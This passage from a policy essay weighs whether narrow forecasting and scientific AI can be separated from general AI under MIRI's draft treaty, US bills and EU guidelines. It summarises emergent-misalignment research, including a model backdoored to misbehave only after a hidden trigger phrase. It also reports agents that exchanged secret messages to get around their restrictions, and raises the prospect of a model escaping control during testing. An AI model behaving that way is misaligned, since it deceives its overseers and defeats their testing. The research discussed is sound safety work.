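All of this concerns questions that resolve within months. Nobody has tested competent AI forecasters over several years, because they haven't existed for that long. Preventing a disaster also requires conditional forecasts, such as how much less likely a war would be if a government sent peacekeepers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tried such questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts interviewed there expect gradual improvement and think the best human forecasters are still ahead.

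The specialised part of these forecasters is usually called a scaffold, a program that takes a general model through a long research process, lets it start helper agents and combines several estimates into one. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, and Astral Codex Ten puts the lead of specialised forecasting systems over plain chatbots at about six months. Scaffolds seem to be getting more useful, because the best bot with a single fixed prompt came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best one in the spring of 2026 came 18th out of 173. Even an excellent scaffold can't make up for a weak model, though.

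Without its scaffold, the forecasting system is a general model that can still write software or draft a contract. The systems useful for forecasting world events are therefore mostly general ones. A policy that allowed only narrow tools would remove nearly all of this forecasting ability, including whatever warning of wars it can give. A ban on superintelligence would not have this effect, because the models that tied with the professionals are not superintelligent.

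Systems that forecast world events, however, reason about what particular leaders will do, one of the abilities that MIRI considers most dangerous. Companies are already selling these systems. Mantic, a British start-up, has worked for the British government, and hedge funds are among the first customers, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A ministry that uses such a system to foresee a war could also use it to work out when a rival is least likely to respond to an attack, whereas a flood model raises no comparable worry.

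### Shared architectures, chips and researchers

Weather is the best evidence that narrow systems can stay narrow, but developers of weather models and chatbots use many of the same methods. *TCBench* (2026), a test of cyclone forecasts, lists AIFS and Huawei's Pangu-Weather as transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and GenCast as a diffusion model, a type also used to generate pictures. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry told KJZZ that most of the people who build AI weather models are software engineers rather than meteorologists. Google DeepMind makes both WeatherNext and the general model Gemini, and Google designs the chips that run them.

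Ideas have mostly passed from general AI research to weather forecasting, rather than the reverse. The direction matters because, if progress on narrow systems speeds up general ones, someone who fears superintelligence has a reason to worry even about weather research. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and weather scientists adopted it later. Google's flood model is an LSTM, an older type of network that Google Translate was using in 2016. The score used to train AIFS ENS comes from the statistics of forecasting, and Lang and Magnusson report that Nvidia and Google DeepMind have adopted the same approach, but for their own weather models.

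Weather forecasting also creates so little demand for AI chips that chipmakers would lose little revenue if every weather agency stopped buying them. Google's cyclone model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Training takes more computing, but European weather services do much of it on public supercomputers, using shared software that ECMWF's *Anemoi* describes.

People are probably the most important thing the two fields share. An engineer who learns to train large networks on atmospheric data can take a better-paid job at a company that is trying to build superintelligence, and methods for training networks more cheaply are useful to both fields. Support for narrow AI will therefore help general AI a little, and a ban that covered research on algorithms, as some drafts would, could restrict weather scientists too. The distinction still holds, because these links don't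 make a weather model any more able to escape its developers' control.

### General agents that build and run specialised models

Specialised and general models have become more closely connected since language models learned to write good code. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) at Google had a language model write a forecasting program, score it on past data, and keep rewriting the versions that did best. For Covid hospitalisations in the United States, this produced 14 programs that beat the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on past data. That forecast averages models from many expert teams and is usually hard to beat.

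Each of the 14 programs is narrow. It predicts hospital admissions and would still work without the language model that wrote it. The language model's breadth was useful during design, for combining ideas from different research groups, but isn't needed to run the programs. This result is some evidence that epidemic forecasting doesn't need a general model, even though a general model made the programs possible.

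Agents can also run specialised systems for people who don't know how. *From question to forecast* (Modigliani, Pidduck and Quintino, 2026) describes an experiment at ECMWF in which researchers asked a general agent, without guidance, to plot the temperature over Italy for the next seven days. They repeated the task ten times across seven forecast datasets. The agent had to find a data service, work out the right codes, decode the file, draw the map and credit the source. The researchers logged 27 points at which it stalled, needed a workaround or failed. Nineteen of these involved finding suitable software or documentation, and at one provider the agent could not get past the login.

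ECMWF's remedy is to give agents "skills", small packages of instructions and scripts written by people who know the service. Among other things, an agent has to learn to distinguish raw model output from an official warning. This matters for public safety because a family that asks an assistant whether to leave before a hurricane needs to hear what the authorities have ordered, and a single model run can't replace that.

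Agents that can use specialised tools complicate a ban. An agent that can call a chess engine plays superhuman chess, and one that can call AIFS forecasts the weather better than any person could unaided. An agent with enough such tools might become superhuman in many fields without any new training. A regulator who tested the agent and the tools separately would miss this, so they would need to assess the agent together with the tools available to it. The tools would not need new restrictions, because an agent does not change a tool such as AIFS by calling it.

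Specialised AI does not strictly depend on these agents either. Engineers built GenCast and the first AIFS before agents could do this work well. Without agents, the next weather model would take longer to write, and a small country's weather service might not be able to afford one. Most of the proposed bans would leave today's agents available. Narrow AI can be distinguished from general AI here too, although a freeze on general AI would slow down some narrow AI.

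### What narrow training does to a general model

Developers can adapt a general model to a single task by training it further, which is known as fine-tuning. This takes relatively little training because the model has already learned the language and much of the subject. Du and colleagues did something similar for Covid. Fine-tuning doesn't make the model narrow, though, because the effects of its earlier training remain. A language model fine-tuned on flood reports for a week is probably better at them, but it can still write computer viruses if it could before.

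Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways unrelated to the task. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI. The model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time in tests.

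The researchers then asked it about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. About 20% of its answers to eight questions they had selected were "misaligned", such as recommending that AI enslave humanity or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. This lower figure is a better guide to how the model would behave in ordinary use.

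Two control experiments help to explain the result. In one, the researchers trained a model on secure code. In the other, they kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. Both models stayed well behaved. The result seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's character. A model that learns to sabotage its users' code may in effect be learning to play someone who doesn't care about them, and such a character answers other questions badly too.

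The change can also stay hidden. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have judged it safe.

Later work strengthened the effect and found a way to reverse it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports instead of code. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, about twice the size of AIFS ENS. So even a small model can have a general character that narrow training can spoil, provided it has learned from text on a wide range of subjects.

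In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined the altered models' internal activity and found a pattern that they associate with morally dubious characters in the training text. A model's answers got worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

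Fine-tuning on harmless data, like the secure code in Betley and colleagues' control, does not seem to have this effect, so there is no reason to expect a language model trained on accurate flood reports to act against its users. A model trained to forecast world events by making money on prediction markets is more of a concern. If some of the profitable examples involved misleading other traders, the model might also start to behave badly outside trading. That is a guess, since none of these experiments used such data, but a developer could check by testing the model's general conduct as well as its forecasts.

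This is the one kind of mixing that defeats the distinction, at least for systems that began as general models. Training them for a narrow job doesn't make them narrow, and it may change how they behave on other tasks. If ECMWF trained AIFS on corrupted weather data, the forecasts would be bad, possibly with terrible consequences, but AIFS only produces forecasts, so the data couldn't change its behaviour in other areas. An inspector judging whether a system is narrow should therefore give much more weight to what its developers trained it on from the beginning than to the last task they gave it.

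## Writing the distinction into law: definitions, compute limits and exemptions

Inspectors can check what data a model was trained on only if the law gives them access to it. MIRI's draft treaty would give them that access for mid-sized models. Other legal texts use different methods to separate the AI that governments should restrict from the AI they should leave alone. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Another bill, S. 2938 in the Senate, would test advanced systems rather than ban them. In Europe, the AI Act is already law, and in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which models count as "general-purpose" under it.

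### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has published the treaty in two versions. The one on If Anyone Builds It is a set of articles with commentary, while Scher and colleagues wrote a research paper that says more about strategy and verification. Both use the same limits on training compute:

| Size of a new training run | What the treaty requires |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, and monitoring |
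| Above 10^24 FLOP | A ban, unless the run has an exemption |

One H100 chip at its rated speed takes about four months to perform 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 cautiously because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. In the web version, they describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

The limits don't depend on how broad a system's abilities are. In the web version, a training run is any process that optimises an AI's parameters, so training a weather model counts in the same way as training a chatbot. Impact monitors like Sentry involve no training, so the limits would not affect them.

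The web version also has a stricter limit, 10^23, for "post-training", which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. A health agency that adapted an old language model to forecast epidemics, as Du and colleagues did with Llama 2, wouldn't have to tell anyone if it used less than 10^22. The article doesn't specify whether successive runs count together toward the limit. Eleven runs of 9 × 10^22, each under the limit, would total about 10^24, so inspectors would have to notice the series and stop it.

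For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the government concerned would send all the training code and an estimate of the compute to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The agency's staff would get supervised access to all the data. If the staff did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, although they could extend the deadline as often as they liked. They could also ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

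Inspecting the training data and code is a good way to distinguish a trajectory optimiser from a general model. If the data contain only orbits and rocket specifications, and the code has no way to take in text, the model cannot draft a contract. A medical model trained on millions of papers would be much harder to classify, because the papers cover many subjects besides medicine.

The draft presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a biologist who secretly trained a large protein model would be in the same legal position as a company trying to build a superintelligent agent. The advantage is that inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the developer intended.

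The agency's Executive Council could, by a two-thirds majority, grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exempt project could exceed the 10^24 compute limit under supervision, or get a presumption of approval below it. Disaster forecasting isn't listed, but it could qualify if the Director-General considers it safe.

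The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. An exemption would need a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes if everyone votes, so six governments could block it. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council starts with only the United States and China. If the two-thirds rule applied there too, either of them could block an exemption for a flood model that a third country needed.

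The named exemptions describe what a system is used for, so an inspector could learn little from them about how broad it is. A self-driving car is a narrow agent, but "medical technology" could include a model with broad knowledge of people and their institutions. MIRI itself doubts that a medical model would stay narrow as it improved. The council would therefore have to examine each system, and should treat a label such as "medical" only as a reason to begin that examination.

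### Chips and research

To enforce the limits, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at their rated speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24, so small clusters are not yet an easy way around the ban.

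The draft lists every supercomputer as an example of a covered cluster. Weather services would therefore have to declare their supercomputers, even to run a model that needed no approval. Under the draft, governments should also aim to keep AI chips away from other computers in these facilities. That would be inconvenient for a weather centre that wants to run physics-based and learned forecasts at the same site.

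The limits on research could affect narrow AI more. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms, and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues call these restrictions narrowly targeted, but the web version's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" covers network architectures, training algorithms, data selection and ways to split training across many chips. Weather scientists work on some of the same methods, and an exemption for training a weather model might not let them publish a more efficient way to train it.

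But that definition leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Engineers could apparently still turn existing general models into better agents by giving them more tools and longer instructions. So the treaty could delay a harmless improvement to a weather model while allowing a more worrying improvement to a general agent.

MIRI's approach has one large practical advantage. Scher and colleagues would first check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, which is probably easier to establish than whether a model is narrow, so most scientists who only want to use today's systems would never need to argue about the definition of narrow AI.

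### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The definition of superintelligence changed between this bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September 2026, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The 23 September press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also include AI that could disempower humanity, however narrow it is.

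The earlier wording could have covered a chatbot that is only as good as people at writing, translation, mathematics and programming. The later wording is better, but it still doesn't specify which people to compare a system with, so it could mean anything from "competent" to "superhuman" on Morris and colleagues' scale. Some of today's general models might already be close to illegal if a court chose the median adult as the standard, but they would probably be far from it if the court chose the best human in each field.

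Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a separate part of the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that wasn't already on the market. The head of the department would adjust the compute threshold every year.

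People who forecast wars or design asteroid missions with existing general models could therefore keep using them, but they couldn't fine-tune the largest ones. The pause has no fixed end date, and a government that was slow to staff the department would prolong it.

Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release contains an exemption for narrow systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His description of the pause is reasonable, because very few specialised models come near 10^25. But the pause would exclude those models only because they are small, and it would apply to a sufficiently large weather model just as it would to a chatbot.

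Narrow systems may fall under another clause whatever their size. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. A narrow system could have the first of these, like the drug-discovery software that proposed toxic molecules in 2022, and people worried about biological models may be glad that the clause could cover such models. Self-modification is a less suitable test because, read literally, it might include a flood model that updates itself every night with new river levels. The department would need to say which changes count.

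These details matter because companies could lose the right to operate and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Standard reports that the prison terms apply to people who recklessly breach certain provisions, which should protect a scientist who honestly misjudges a borderline case. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order developers to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

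### What critics say about the bill

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, comes close to saying this. It describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that reached the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also warns that AI has helped create new viruses.

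This appears to be deliberate. Casar says in the September 23 release that the bill would immediately halt dangerous abilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI without humans. The bill is therefore considerably broader than its title, and it may not suit someone who wants to ban only a future superintelligence and keep today's general models as they are.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticised the bill when the sponsors announced it, before they published the later wording. ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and research, and that a ban would sacrifice these benefits based on predictions, when many of the worst risks remain speculative. Its president, Daniel Castro, favours doing safety research alongside development. ITIF does not discuss whether narrow systems could provide the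 medical benefits, in which case a ban would sacrifice less.

ITIF also argues that China would not stop just because the United States did. MIRI's researchers largely agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They conclude that the ban must be global, whereas Castro concludes that America should lead. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would start without them.

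The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes a position between these two. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports an AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, but he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. His criticism also predates the bill's final wording, but the ban in that version is still permanent. In this respect the bill goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, which sets conditions for lifting its ban.

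The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

### S. 2938 and the European guidelines

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and define advanced systems as those above 10^26 operations, according to ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results. The programme would also develop options, possibly including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

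According to the summary on Congress Docket, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can operate on its own for long periods as well as outperform people cognitively. This is closer to Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence than the Sanders and Casar definition is. Because it includes autonomy, it would make it easier to leave out a superhuman system that only answers questions. Since the bill mainly requires testing, a mistake in its definition would do less damage than a mistake in a criminal ban.

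The energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it. In MIRI's web version, the Director-General could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, though only for 30 days unless the council agreed. Requiring congressional approval protects developers from sudden changes, but Congress may act too slowly if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls quickly.

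The European Commission's guidelines come closest to making the distinction between narrow and general AI a legal test. Under the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Producing language is a rough sign of breadth because people use language for almost every kind of task.

The test is only a presumption. A model that transcribes speech produces text and may exceed the compute threshold, but the Commission doesn't consider it general-purpose because it does only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines also exclude models trained just to play chess or video games, or to simulate the weather or other physical systems. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it can do a wide enough range of tasks.

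These examples fit forecasting and asteroid software very well, but they are less helpful for a biological model that produces DNA sequences. Such a model is narrow under the guidelines, whether or not its sequences are dangerous. The Commission was deciding which developers have to document their models and meet the AI Act's other duties, and wrongly excluding a weather model would matter little for that purpose. A country that used the same test in a ban on dangerous AI would need a separate rule for biology.

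Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^24, or 13 times MIRI's limit on post-training. The two rules have different purposes, but the difference shows how much more cautious a treaty to prevent extinction would be.

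### Where existing models fall

The table below illustrates how well these rules separate narrow systems from general ones. GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind weather model, trained for about four weeks on 32 chips. At the chips' rated speed this comes to 2.1 × 10^22 operations, but chips rarely sustain that speed, so the real figure is lower. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, ESM3 designs proteins, and Evo 2 models DNA. DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model from China, released in January 2025. Its compute figure is Epoch AI's estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues.

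The table treats each model as a new training run and leaves aside exemptions and tests of dangerous abilities. The figures are approximate.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI treaty | EU guidelines | Sanders and Casar pause | S. 2938 testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphCast | Up to 2 × 10^22 | Approval if above 10^22 | Not general-purpose | No | No |
| AlphaFold 3 | 4 × 10^22 | Approval | Not general-purpose | No | No |
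| ESM3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Ban | Probably not general-purpose | No | No |
| Evo 2 | 2 × 10^24 | Ban | Probably not general-purpose | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Ban | General-purpose | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Ban | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | Yes | Yes |

Two narrow models, ESM3 and Evo 2, exceed MIRI's compute limit along with the general ones. ESM3 exceeds it by less than 10%, so its developers could probably have trained a slightly smaller version. They could also ask for an exemption, but a council worried about engineered pandemics might have good reasons to refuse, since the models that some people want exempted for medicine may be the same ones that others fear could be used to make biological weapons.

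The American bills have the opposite problem. Their thresholds are too high to cover any specialised model in the table, but they are also too high to cover DeepSeek-R1, a general model that can reason, write and program. A limit between 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 would sort these six models correctly, but only because of which models are in the table. If GPT-3 were added, no limit would sort them all correctly, because GPT-3 was general but took only about 3 × 10^23, less than either ESM3 or Evo 2.

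A rule that doesn't cover DeepSeek-R1 may be acceptable if its purpose is to stop superintelligence, since R1 is far from superintelligent, but MIRI wants a wider safety margin.

### How quickly the limits go out of date

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, as in the estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite, the time until a model's ability fits under a fixed limit is

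years = ln(*C* / *L*) / ln 3

where *C* is the compute originally used and *L* is the limit. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24, so its ability would fit under 10^24 after ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.3 years. These are the results for the main limits, counted from when developers trained each model:

| Limit | DeepSeek-R1's ability | Grok 4's ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 (S. 2938) | Already under | 1.5 years |
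| 10^25 (Sanders and Casar) | Already under | 3.6 years |
| 10^24 (MIRI's ban) | 1.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 10^22 (MIRI's approval rule) | 5.5 years | 9.8 years |

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so by this calculation developers could have trained an equally capable model below the compute limit in MIRI's ban since the spring of 2026. They would still need approval until about the middle of 2030. After that, they could train one without telling anyone, unless the agency had lowered its limits.

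The rate is an average over past models and could change. If the compute needed only halved each year, it would take 2 years before a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 could be trained with less than 10^24, and about 8.6 years with less than 10^22. Training a model on a stronger model's answers could speed up progress. MIRI's ban on algorithmic research would presumably slow it, which is the main reason for such an intrusive rule.

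The other remedy is to lower the limits, but this would restrict narrow AI more. To hold the permitted level of general ability constant, the agency would have to divide its 10^24 limit by three every year. After about three years, the limit would fall below the compute used for AlphaFold 3. After five, it would be about 4 × 10^21, a fifth of the upper estimate for GraphCast. Specialised models would also come to need less compute to train, so scientists might still be able to reproduce these two, but training larger and better ones without an exemption would become increasingly difficult. An exemption for weather models could be essential five years into the treaty, even if it seems unnecessary at the start.

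The Sanders and Casar bill would let an official revise the threshold annually, which is often enough if the official does it. Developers would presumably lobby for a higher threshold each year, since larger training runs would have become normal. A legislature could instead write the threshold's expected decline into the law and require officials to give reasons for departing from it.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

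If lawmakers wanted to exempt narrow models from a compute limit, they would also need to define "narrow". PauseAI is reluctant to offer a definition because it expects developers to stretch the word. A company could sell a general model for a single job and call it specialised. PauseAI would rather have regulators test models for dangerous abilities, regardless of how they are labelled.

This worry seems justified. Maven was a specialised military product with Claude inside it, and a broad exemption for specialised products might have covered both. Such an exemption could also cover the model inside a hospital assistant or a disaster-planning system. A test based on what the underlying model can do would give the same result whoever bought the product.

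Ability tests also handle small models better than compute limits do. They could catch a small biological model that helps design a virus, or a general model trained with unusually little compute. A trajectory optimiser would easily pass most of the tests, because it has no inputs or outputs for tasks such as writing a virus or persuading a voter. Its developers could show this, much as Miotti wants developers to demonstrate bounds in advance.

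Developers have to build at least part of a model before anyone can test it, which could be too late for a system that might escape control during testing. Tests can also miss abilities that a model shows only under particular conditions. Betley and colleagues, for example, trained a model to misbehave after a hidden phrase. Some definitions also rely on properties that a regulator couldn't safely test, such as whether a system could destroy humanity, which is the criterion for superintelligence in MIRI's web version.

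The "precursor characteristics" in the Sanders and Casar bill are meant to solve this, because inspectors can test for deception or help with weapons without risking extinction. But each is a matter of degree. A search engine helps a little with weapons research, and a chess program may set a trap for its opponent. Regulators would need to specify how much help or deception is too much and keep updating the tests.

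### Intended use and licences

Lawmakers could instead exempt a use, such as predicting floods or steering a car. People can understand such a rule without knowing how a model works, and it gives weather services some certainty before they spend money on training. But it also encourages the relabelling that PauseAI expects. Use can also change after approval, because a general model that a hospital buys to summarise records keeps its other abilities.

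Lawmakers could reduce this problem by basing the exemption on how developers build the system. They might require that the training data come only from the field in question, that the system produce only certain outputs, and that developers apply again before they add new kinds of data or connect it to other software. GraphCast would qualify easily, but a language model fine-tuned on flood reports would not, because it was trained on general text first. Du and colleagues' Covid forecaster would fail for the same reason, even though it is useful and probably harmless, so health agencies would need another way to get permission.

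Licensing could let an official consider compute, data, test results and intended use together, and attach conditions that would be hard to write into a general rule. For example, an agency might let a public health institute use a broad model but forbid the institute to connect it to laboratory equipment. Charters under the Sanders and Casar bill would work roughly like this for systems above 10^25, as would MIRI's approvals for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

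Some AI companies now accept a version of this idea. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models, independent tests, and government power to block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still considers a pause or a ban infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied that Congress must ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

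Licences depend heavily on the officials who grant them. A cautious agency could keep a small weather service waiting for months, while a large company would have lawyers to speed up its application. Under MIRI's rule, an application counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. This would help the weather service, but only weakly, because the agency can extend the deadline without limit. Officials could also approve a dangerous system because they didn't understand it or were under political pressure.

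The most workable rule would probably use compute to decide which projects regulators examine, and training data and outputs to decide which of those are narrow. Regulators would still test narrow systems in fields such as biology for dangerous abilities, and would require a licence for general systems above the compute threshold. An asteroid tracker would almost certainly be too small for any of these requirements to apply. The developers of a very large trajectory optimiser would have to submit its data and code, and should then get an exemption. Engineers who wanted to train a new general model to design an asteroid mission would need the same licence as anyone else training a general model of that size, even if they promised to use it only for asteroids.
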